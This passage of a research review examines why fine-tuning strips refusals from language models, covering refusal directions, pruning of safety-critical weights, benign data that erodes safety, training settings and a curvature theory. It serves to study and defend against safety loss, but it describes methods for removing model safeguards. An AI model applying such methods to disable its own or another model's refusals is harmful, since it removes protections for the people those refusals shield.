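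They allow that the direction could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Some attacks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. This agrees with the evidence in the previous section that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful from harmless text after they stop refusing.

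This doesn't show how fine-tuning removes refusals. The team also fine-tuned the Llama 3 model on harmful examples, which reduced its refusals to zero, but they compared only the results of the two methods. Fine-tuning might weaken the same direction, or it might leave the direction unchanged and alter how later layers respond to it.

### Safety-critical weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that safety depends on in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight separately by its importance for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then isolated the weights that mattered for refusals but little for anything else. Removing these weights, fewer than 3% of the total, raised the attack success rate from 0% to over 90%.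 They did the same with ranks, the independent patterns that make up each weight matrix, and found that fewer than 100 out of 4,096, about 2.5%, were critical to safety.

The damage to other abilities was modest by the team's standard, an average accuracy above 0.5 on six tests, compared with 0.58 for the original model. But random guessing would score about 0.375 on these tests, which offer two or four choices per question, so a model at 0.5 has lost roughly 40% of the original's margin over guessing. The team also judged attacks by phrase matching, which could count a damaged model's confused answers as successes. One of the rank experiments is more convincing, because attack success on plain requests rose to 71% while accuracy stayed at 0.58.

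Safety and general ability share many of their most important weights. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, including those that also served ordinary tasks, accuracy fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important safety rank lowered it to 0.38. The 3% therefore covers only the weights that can be separated from general ability, and safety also uses others.

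If fine-tuning undid safety by overwriting these weights, freezing them should help preserve it. To test this, the team froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model on 10, 50 or 100 harmless examples from Alpaca.

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
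| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped when there were ten examples, but made almost no difference with 50 or more, even when it covered two-thirds of the model. (All these rates are far above the 16.1% that Qi, Zeng and colleagues recorded after Alpaca training in 2023, perhaps partly because their judge counted only clearly harmful answers.)

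The team suggests that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism. A simpler possibility is that changes in earlier layers stop the frozen weights from having any effect. A weight of 2 turns an input of 3 into an output of 6, but if earlier layers change so that the input is 0, the output is 0 too. Sparse safety weights explain why someone can cut safety out of a model with little other damage, but not why training on harmless instructions removes it, since that happens even when those weights are frozen.

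### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that only a single direction controls refusal. They searched for such directions using optimisation instead of comparing average activations, and found whole regions of them in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They describe each region as a cone, which contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative coefficients. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

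The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model it tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones. The team attributes this to the larger models' longer activation vectors (5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one), which have room for more separate directions.

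Directions at right angles to each other can still belong to the same mechanism, because a model's later layers mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one refusal direction also weakened another at right angles to it. The team therefore introduced a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass only if removing either one leaves the other just as strong in every layer considered. Several directions passed. Each suppressed refusals less well than the one before it, but removing four or more together suppressed them better than removing the original average-difference direction.

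Arditi and colleagues showed that removing one direction is enough to suppress refusal. That result still holds, but Wollschläger and colleagues showed that it isn't the only direction that works. Having several directions adds protection if any one of them can produce a refusal, because the others then act as backups, but it adds points of failure if a refusal needs all of them. The experiments suggest a mixture, since removing one independent direction has some effect and removing several has more.

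The team optimised all of these directions to reproduce the same example answers, which it had generated with the original average-difference direction. It acknowledges that using the same targets may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the rest. Yet pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that the directions share a core of internal features, while other features mostly affect the style of the refusal.

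### Whether any part of the model serves safety alone

If safety had its own subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of some chosen directions in a model's weights, developers could protect it by filtering every later update. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They built one subspace from the main directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version, and another from the main directions of a change made by safety training alone. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each update lay in these subspaces.

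Updates from training on mathematics and on harmful answers were no more concentrated in the main alignment directions than in a random subspace. A subspace with a quarter of the directions contained about a quarter of the update. But the part of the update inside the main alignment directions affected behaviour more than an equally large random part. It improved the model's mathematics after training on mathematics, and increased harmfulness after training on harmful answers. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions and that they have no special connection with safety.

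Their results are less clear for models trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this training raised the average harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update in the top quarter of the alignment directions gave a score of 1.56, compared with 1.40 for a random quarter, while accuracy in mathematics was 75% either way. This looks like a partial separation of harm from usefulness. But a defence could not rely on it, because in the smallest Qwen model, keeping the top quarter instead of a random one raised accuracy in mathematics (53% against 50%) and made almost no difference to harmfulness (1.65 against 1.64).

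The team also compared the main directions of different updates. With the alignment update as the reference, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most with each other. With safety training alone as the reference, the mathematics update overlapped with it most. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on refusals, so their updates should overlap more than others do if both act on a common safety region. These results are therefore evidence against a separate safety region, although they may partly reflect what the fine-tuning runs have in common, such as the starting model.

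The claim about activations is weaker. The team recorded activations on mathematics problems and two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. This measure compares the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss a direction that separates the groups perfectly. Suppose harmless requests produce the activations (10, −1) and (−10, −1), and harmful ones produce (10, 1) and (−10, 1). The two groups have identical main directions because nearly all the variation is in the first number, but the second number is always −1 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones.

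The original refusal-direction study tested whether a direction controls refusal, while Ponkshe's team tested whether any region serves only safety. A direction can control refusal and also serve other functions. The team's findings also conflict less with those of Wei and colleagues than they appear to, since Wei and colleagues too found that the most important safety ranks are essential for ordinary tasks. Wei and colleagues isolated safety only after setting aside what it shares with general ability, a step that Ponkshe's team did not take.

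### The size of the change that safety training makes

The claim that safety training itself makes a low-rank change to the weights is the least tested of the three. Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model with a low-rank change, but this doesn't establish the claim, because undoing a behaviour may take a much simpler change than creating it did.

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) provides the closest measurement, though of activations rather than weights. Nakamura ran base and aligned versions of three models on 200 harmful requests and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The effective rank of this shift is the number of directions needed to account for 95% of its total squared size. If three directions contribute 90%, 6% and 4%, for example, the effective rank is two.

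An aligned model normally receives requests in a chat template, with markers that show who is speaking, while the base model receives plain text. Comparing them this way includes the effect of the markers in the measured difference. Giving both models the same template reduced the measured rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
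| Effective rank with templates matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Reduction from matching templates | 3.9 times | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Similarity to the refusal direction, templates matched | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Similarity after also subtracting the shift on harmless requests | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Refusals before and after removing the top three directions | 97% → 80% | 99% → 0% | 96% → 54% |

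Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Matching the templates did not reveal the refusal direction, because the largest part of the shift was an average displacement shared by harmful and harmless requests. The main direction resembled the one Arditi and colleagues had found only after Nakamura subtracted this displacement.

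The template problem does not undermine their result, because they compared harmful and harmless requests within one model and one format. If anything, the correction strengthens the low-rank account, since it shows that earlier comparisons of base and aligned models would have made the shift look more spread out than it is. But a single direction explains refusal much better in some models than in others. Stopping refusals took removing one direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and about twenty in Llama.

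Concepts unrelated to safety also have a low rank. In two of the models, differences such as English versus French, or questions versus statements, had an effective rank only about two to three times as high as that of safety. If many concepts each occupy a few directions and most of them survive fine-tuning, low rank alone cannot explain why refusals fail to survive it.

### What happens to refusal directions during fine-tuning

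In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on ten harmful examples and measured how strongly harmful requests activated its original refusal cone. Activation fell steadily during training. When they re-estimated the cone from the partly trained model, it had rotated away from its original position. A growing share of each update also lay inside the cone. All three changes closely tracked the rise in attack success. They conclude that refusals disappear because fine-tuning displaces the structures behind them, and that general forgetting is not an adequate explanation.

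This is the most direct evidence that fine-tuning affects the refusal directions, but the timing alone does not prove the conclusion, because many quantities rise or fall steadily while a model trains and would track attack success equally well. A comparison with other concepts would help, since general forgetting should displace those too. The proposed defence provides better support. It penalises changes inside the cone while the model learns ordinary tasks, and it kept attack success close to that of the original model. Holding activations in place may work better than freezing weights because it also blocks changes that arrive from earlier layers.

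### Why similar refusals leave a single direction

Neither the directions nor the cones explain why refusal is so concentrated when harmful requests vary so enormously. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, August 2026) traces the concentration to the first word of the refusals, which connects the low-rank account to the one about opening tokens.

The argument starts with the activation in the last layer, just before the model writes its first token. The model has a vector wₖ for each token k in its vocabulary, and gives a token a higher score the better the activation lines up with that vector. When training teaches the model to begin with token r, the loss pushes this activation in the direction

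w_r − Σ p(k) wₖ,

where p(k) is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. The sum is the average of the token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with "I", the first term is the same whatever the request was about. Requests about fraud, weapons and malware then all push the activation in nearly the same direction, unless the model's predictions for them differ a great deal.

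To measure this concentration, Labunets uses the stable rank. Ordinary rank counts even the faintest extra pattern as a full dimension, whereas stable rank divides the total squared strength of all the patterns in a matrix by that of the strongest:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Here the σ's are the matrix's singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern, and σ₁ is the largest. If the squared singular values are 100 and 1, the ordinary rank is 2 but the stable rank is 1.01. If they are 50 and 50, both ranks are 2.

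The stable rank of the table that records each refusal's first token is exactly 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, 2 if half start with the most common one, and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 tokens. The Llama 2 chat model began about 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I", so if its training data was similar, the stable rank would be at most about 1.04. Each model family that Arditi and colleagues studied also had one or two typical opening tokens for refusals.

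Labunets tested the argument on a 1-billion-parameter chat model from the OLMo 2 family, first checking whether these pushes resemble the refusal direction. For 60 harmful requests at a time, Labunets took one very small training step per request and recorded how the activations moved. Training on refusals moved them, on average, along the refusal direction. Training on harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The stable ranks of these movements were only about 1 to 3, close to those of the activation differences from which the refusal direction comes. But the match was only partial, because the less prominent directions overlapped much less, especially in the middle layers.

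The result for random words suggests that a reply can weaken refusal without being harmful, so long as it starts with something other than a refusal. But the random words followed harmful requests, so the test does not show that harmless requests with ordinary answers have the same effect.

Labunets next kept 80 harmful requests fixed and paired them with refusals drawn from a larger set of openings, which raised the stable rank of the training gradients. The increase levelled off quickly in the last layer, where the model's own predictions did not change with the wording of the refusals, but it was about twice as large by the middle of the model.

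In the most informative experiment, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Labunets trained each version until it refused at least 60% of the questions, then removed its average-difference direction. Versions with more varied openings had activation changes of higher stable rank and lost fewer of their refusals. The largest drop in the refusal rate over the course of training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of about seven of the 40 answers.

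Labunets controlled the openings, so this is reasonable evidence that varying them caused the greater robustness, at least in this model. The role of stable rank is less certain, because it rose with robustness but the experiment did not change it independently of the wording. The versions also needed different amounts of training to reach 60%, and removing the direction had its largest effect only within a short stretch of training.

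The finding that base models already contain the refusal direction is also in some tension with the idea that refusal training creates it. In Labunets' tests, removing the corresponding direction from the OLMo base model had a negligible effect, but that model already hardly refused. Both results make sense if pre-training supplies a representation of harm and refusal training connects it to one standard opening. The average-difference direction would then partly represent harm and partly represent that opening.

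Varied refusal openings would probably make an attack harder without preventing it, and Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence. Labunets tested removing only one direction, and calculated that direction from the same requests used to test the attack. Nakamura's results for Qwen and Llama show that removing ten or twenty directions can work where removing one does not.

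The experiments did not test whether the chemistry refusals would survive further fine-tuning. The closest evidence is the experiment by Huang, Chen and Dong described earlier, in which models trained on narrower refusals lost their safety faster, though the lack of variety may not have been the reason. Someone could settle this by using Labunets' method of changing the opening while keeping the requests fixed, then applying ordinary fine-tuning instead of removing a direction.

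## Damage from ordinary fine-tuning dynamics

The remaining explanation does not depend on any special property of safety training. Fine-tuning changes a model to fit new data, and nothing in the loss preserves what the model learned before, so refusals may fade as any other skill can. The rebound force described earlier does not depend on such a property either, since its formula has no term for pre-training.

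Harmful fine-tuning examples pair a dangerous request with a compliant answer, so lowering the loss on them makes compliance more likely. It is harder to explain why ten such examples change the answers to hundreds of requests on other topics. Harmless examples contain no dangerous requests, so the loss on them does not depend on whether the model would refuse one. This explains why refusals could change, but not why they nearly always weaken, or why some harmless datasets do far more damage than others.

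### Training settings

In their work on the first few output tokens, Qi and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the two cases. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model twice on each dataset. The second run used warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of each update) starts small and rises to its full value over the first ten updates.

| Fine-tuning data | Attack success, no warm-up | Attack success, with warm-up |
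|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |
| Persona conversations | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% |

When a model was trained on dialogue summaries for more than 600 updates, a gentler start over the first ten removed about nine-tenths of the damage. The model learned to summarise just as well, scoring 51.9 instead of 51.7. Most of the damage therefore had little to do with learning the task.

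The optimiser is a likely reason. Qi and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. At the first update the estimate rests on a single batch, so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient. Warm-up makes these early steps smaller. It can't help much when the examples are harmful, because all of the roughly 50 updates push towards compliance and a slow start only delays the result.

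In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor training settings cause much of the harm that people attribute to harmless data. They fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined before each update. The best settings cut attack success from 16.0% to 4.6% and slightly raised the model's instruction-following score. On Alpaca, attack success fell from 18.5% to 8.1%. Good settings also helped smaller models from other families, but left more damage. After training on Dolly, attack success fell from 63% to 13% for a Qwen model and from 49% to 18% for a Phi model.

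The team got a still lower rate on Dolly, 2.7%, by keeping a running average of the weights during training:

average after update t = η × (previous average) + (1 − η) × (current weights).

Kim and colleagues say that the average preserves safety knowledge from the original model, but their formula does not support this. The original weights' share of the average after t updates is ηᵗ. With η = 0.25, the setting that gave 2.7%, this share is less than one in a million after ten updates. An average weighted so heavily toward recent updates should also do little smoothing, so the benefit may depend on some detail of the training that is not in the formula.

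The distance the weights move from their original values explains only part of the damage, and the direction they move in seems to matter more. Penalising that distance directly reduced attack success after fine-tuning on Dolly only from 16.0% to 14.4%, and did not reduce it after Alpaca. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the rates to 4.8% for Dolly and 9.8% for Alpaca.

Gentle training also protects safety less well over longer runs. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, full fine-tuning of the Llama 3.1 chat model on 100 Alpaca examples raised attack success from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, attack success fell to 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Harmless data can apparently damage safety both through a few rough early updates and gradually over many updates, and good training settings mainly reduce the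 early damage.

### Whether refusals fade faster than other skills

If refusals are lost through ordinary forgetting, they should be about as fragile as anything else the model learned equally recently. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares refusals with two other skills, answering science questions (SciQ) and answering questions about news articles. The researchers trained chat models on each skill, then on 100 Alpaca examples.

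| Skill and model | Score of chat model | After training on the skill | After 100 Alpaca examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised attack success from 0% to between 60% and 86% in models with extra safety training. The paper concludes that safety is unusually fragile. But the skill training taught the models very little, and Llama got worse at science, so the test mostly compares old knowledge with recently reinforced refusals. Only the Qwen model trained on news learned much, and it kept about four-fifths of its gain after Alpaca training. In the other three cases, Alpaca training lowered performance by more than the skill training had raised it. A fairer test would teach the models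 a skill they lacked.

Training on the 100 examples also lowered the Llama chat model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, while the LoRA version stayed at 68.2%. The 13.6-point drop makes it hard to separate damage to safety from general damage to the model.

Refusals may still fail more abruptly than knowledge does. A model that always picks its most likely opening will refuse every time if it favours refusal by 60% to 40%, and never if the odds are reversed. Because refusals mostly share an opening, one shift can flip many of them together, whereas exam answers differ and the model favours them by different margins, so they fail one by one.

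The paper's activation measurements are consistent with this explanation. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the signal for compliant words ended higher. Copying the final-layer activation from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final activation determines the first word almost by itself, so copying it would restore the lead wherever the damage had occurred.

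Ten safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. We would expect such rapid relearning if fine-tuning had masked the refusals instead of erasing them. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reaches a similar view after finding that the loss on harmful content keeps its overall shape through fine-tuning.

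Rehearsing stored examples, a remedy for ordinary forgetting, also protects refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned a Mistral model on three tasks in turn while training it to reproduce its original output scores on 500 stored examples, 350 of them harmful requests. The model's attack success rate ended an average of 5.4 points below where it started, whereas fine-tuning on the tasks alone raised it. Because the stored examples included refusals, the result does not show that refusals fade at the same speed as everything else.

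### Which harmless examples do the damage

Forgetting alone would suggest that all harmless data are about equally risky. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, showed that they are not. They looked for the harmless examples whose effect on the model most resembles that of harmful ones. A small update on an example z, with learning rate η, lowers the loss on another example z′ by approximately

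η × g(z) · g(z′),

where g is the gradient of the loss. Suppose a harmful example has the gradient (3, 1). Training on a recipe with the gradient (1, 0) will also lower the loss on the harmful example, because the product is 3. A recipe with the gradient (−1, 1) will raise it, because the product is −2.

The team compared gradients over only the first ten tokens of each answer, which it found more informative. It also ranked examples by how closely their activations resembled those for harmful examples. It then fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B chat model on 100 examples at a time and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

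| 100 training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random, from Alpaca | 13.0% |
| The same, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Requests for lists, from Alpaca | 39.4% |
| Mathematics, from Alpaca | 56.3% |
| Selected from Alpaca by gradient | 66.5% |
| Selected from Alpaca by activation | 71.0% |
| Openly harmful | 65.8% |

The selected harmless examples, many of them lists or calculations, did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. The rewriting experiment is the most revealing because it changed the format of the answers, for instance by putting "1." at the start, but not their topics. He et al. suggest that such data may shift the start of a reply from an apology to "1.", which would link their result to the shallow-alignment account.

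Similarity to harmful data alone did not reliably identify the examples that damaged safety. When the team ranked examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful ones, fine-tuning on the 100 least similar Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the most similar. The ranking worked once the team subtracted each example's similarity to refusals, and the lowest-ranked examples then gave a rate of 3.8%. Training on an example can make harmful answers less likely but reduce the likelihood of refusals even more, so refusals still become less likely relative to harmful answers.

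*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples least similar to harmful data still gave attack success rates of 53% to 55%, and concludes that harmful gradients are not necessary for the damage. But as the paper describes it, this ranking used only similarity to harmful examples, a method He and colleagues had already found unreliable. A second selection method, which left rates of 62% to 71%, supports the conclusion better.

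The similarities are also very small. On a scale from −1 to 1, similarity to harmful examples was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and about −0.04 for random Alpaca examples. Yet training on 100 of the GSM8K problems gave an attack success rate of 41.0%, about the same as training on lists. Qi and colleagues recorded only 3.3% after training on GSM8K. They used a lower learning rate and larger batches, which may account for much of the gap, although the two teams also used different test requests and judges.

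Later studies disagree about whether guardrails weaken more or less when fine-tuning data resemble the data used for safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) finds that they weaken more, even if the fine-tuning data are harmless. Kim and colleagues observed the reverse in a small comparison. ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations, resembled safety data more than Alpaca or Dolly did, but training on 15,000 of its examples gave an attack success rate of 0%. They note that even ORCA's similarity score was tiny, at 0.013, and doubt that similarity alone can explain the outcome.

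Both findings could be true if they involve different kinds of similarity. Data with similar requests but compliant answers might overwrite refusals, while data with similarly careful answers might reinforce them. Neither study separates similarity of requests from similarity of answers. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes both data similarity and context overlap in its theory of how much safety a model must give up to gain a capability. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues object to scoring examples one at a time and instead compare the whole dataset with safe and harmful references.

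### Large gradients and short answers

A simpler way to pick out risky examples is to look only at the size of their gradients, not the direction. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* does this with 3,000 examples at a time from Dolly.

| Examples chosen | Attack success, Qwen 2.5 7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
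| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

In a separate test that trained models on four tasks in sequence, using the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models learned slightly less. The large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write much more. He et al. had noticed that raw gradients favour short answers and corrected for it. Gradient size may therefore partly reflect answer length, and lists and one-word labels may both be risky because they don't start the way a chat model's answer would.

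The paper interprets the damage as a return to pre-training, based on two findings it calls preliminary. First, the Llama model's KL divergence from its pre-trained version was 0.51 after training on the largest gradients, compared with 0.68 after training on middling ones. Even after training on the largest gradients, though, the model was still much closer to the original chat model, with a divergence of 0.14. Second, the researchers compared the direction of the gradients with the direction back to the pre-trained weights, using the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the model. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for middling ones, but there was no difference in the middle layers.

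Any training that moves a chat model towards short, plain answers might bring it closer to its base version, because base models lack the chat model's habits. This would not require any pull from the pretraining data.

### Why a random update should miss safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally damage safety. The damage is puzzling because, if safety depends on a few directions in a space of billions of weights, such fine-tuning should almost never touch them.

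A random update in n dimensions has, on average, d/n of its squared length inside any fixed d-dimensional subspace. For a model with 7 billion weights and 100 sensitive directions, this fraction is 100/7,000,000,000, or about 0.000000014. Its square root gives the length of the part inside the subspace, about 0.012% of the update's total length.

The direction of a weight change clearly matters a great deal in removing refusals. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to every weight of a model, its refusals disappeared at a standard deviation of about 0.004, while its helpfulness declined more slowly. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most refusals in six updates, which move each weight by roughly 0.00012 at most at the learning rate that Qi and colleagues used. That is over 30 times less than the standard deviation of the noise.

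For harmful data there is no paradox, because the gradient points into the sensitive subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues are interested in harmless data, whose gradient may begin by pointing elsewhere. They measure safety by the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal answers, and the damage is the drop in this number. Near the starting weights θ*, the damage from a small change Δθ is about

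½ Δθᵀ F Δθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in each direction. The sensitive subspace consists of the d directions with the strongest response. The theory then requires three conditions:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** nearly all of F's total strength lies in those d directions, and each has a strength of at least λ.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the part of the fine-tuning gradient g that lies in the sensitive subspace is no longer than a small number ε.
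- **Curvature coupling:** as the model moves, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, the part of Hg in that subspace, weighted by the square root of F, has a length of at least γ.

### From a bending path to fourth-power growth

The theory treats training as a smooth movement down the slope of the fine-tuning loss, dθ/dt = −g(θ). Differentiating once more gives the acceleration, Hg. The weights after a short time t are therefore

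θ(t) = θ* − t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³.

The term in t hardly enters the sensitive subspace, because of the second condition. The term in t² does, because of the third, and its weighted length there is at least γt²/2. Damage is half the square of this length, so it grows as

½ × (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

(The paper's statement of the law has an extra factor of λ, which its proof does not produce.)

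For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −x − xy, and the damage to safety is ½y². The first step changes only x, which is harmless. But as x grows, the slope of the loss in y grows too, so y starts to change. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2. The damage is then about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16, from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

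This is a plausible way for a harmless task to become harmful, and it explains why a defence that checks only the initial gradient might fail. The general law is less well supported than the example, because the formula for damage leaves out terms of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small. At t = 0.1, for example, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001. The proof subtracts an error of order t³, so it does not establish that damage is at least proportional to t⁴.

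A small change to the example, not taken from the paper, shows that the gap matters. If the damage is ½(y − x²/2)², the safe region is a curved valley instead of a straight one. At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction and all three conditions hold. The path bends as before, but now it nearly follows the valley floor. The damage grows only as t⁸/128, and at t = 0.2 it is about 0.00000002, some 10,000 times less than in the straight valley. The damage therefore depends on whether the path bends away from the safe region, which may be bending too. An appendix to the paper allows the sensitive directions to rotate, but its result requires an extra condition that the coupling is stronger than the effect of the rotation.

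### What the curvature experiments measured

Springer and colleagues first checked that F is concentrated in a few directions. They estimated it from 100 safe answers, after compressing each block of weights to 4,096 dimensions. Some concentration was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 examples can have at most 100 non-zero strengths. They also did not compare safety with anything else. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compared refusals with science questions and found that both were concentrated, but refusals more so. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions.

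The same paper casts some doubt on the idea that safety sits in unusually sharp directions. Safety training made the model's sensitivity on refusals about 100 times weaker across most layers, and fine-tuning then raised it 11-fold in one part of the last layer. This may be because sensitivity falls as the model becomes more confident in refusing. For a model that refuses with probability p, the sensitivity to a change in the log-odds of refusal is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. The sharpening during fine-tuning may therefore result from the model's loss of confidence rather than cause it.

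In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
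| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected by gradient | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Inserting the actual change in weights into the formula for damage gives an overlap score. With full fine-tuning, this score was higher for harmful data and bad advice than for ordinary tasks, but it did not clearly distinguish the selected Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness well.

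The score can be calculated only after fine-tuning, so it can flag a damaged model before anyone tests its answers but cannot be used to assess a dataset before training. It also does not show how the weights reached the sensitive directions. The team did not measure the curvature coupling, which would take too much computation for models of this size, or track damage over time, so the experiments test neither the bending path nor the fourth-power law.

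### Whether the damage is inevitable

The paper's table shows that fine-tuning did not always increase harmfulness. With LoRA, the Llama model scored 1.10 after fine-tuning on either dialogue summaries or mathematics, compared with 1.11 before. The paper nevertheless says that every run increased harmfulness, and it describes damage to safety as structurally inevitable under its conditions.

The theory makes damage inevitable partly by assuming that the starting model is optimal, with answers to safety-related requests that match the ideal distribution exactly. Any change to those answers then makes them worse. Real models have room to improve. For example, LoRA training on Alpaca lowered the Llama 3.1 chat model's attack success rate from 6.2% to 2.4%. Springer and colleagues show in an appendix that they can replace optimality with the weaker assumption that the damage is at least the quadratic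 formula minus a cubic error. But this still rules out any sizeable improvement in safety from a small update, so it assumes much of what the theory is supposed to show.

The warm-up result is harder to explain as smooth movement down a slope, where warm-up would change the model's speed but not its path. Warming up over ten updates reduces training by the equivalent of about 4.5 full-sized updates, which is less than 1% of a 600-update run. Even if damage grew with the fourth power of training time, this reduction should have lowered it by only about 3%. For dialogue summaries, warm-up reduced the increase in attack success by about 90%.

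The timing also fits large, noisy early steps better than a smoothly bending path. A fourth-power law predicts almost no damage at first and rapid growth later, but when models were fine-tuned on dialogue summaries without warm-up, most of the damage appeared within ten updates and then levelled off. Curvature could still contribute to the slower damage that builds up over thousands of examples, such as the rise to 44.8% with LoRA, but testing that would require measuring the coupling during training.

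## Where the accounts predict different things

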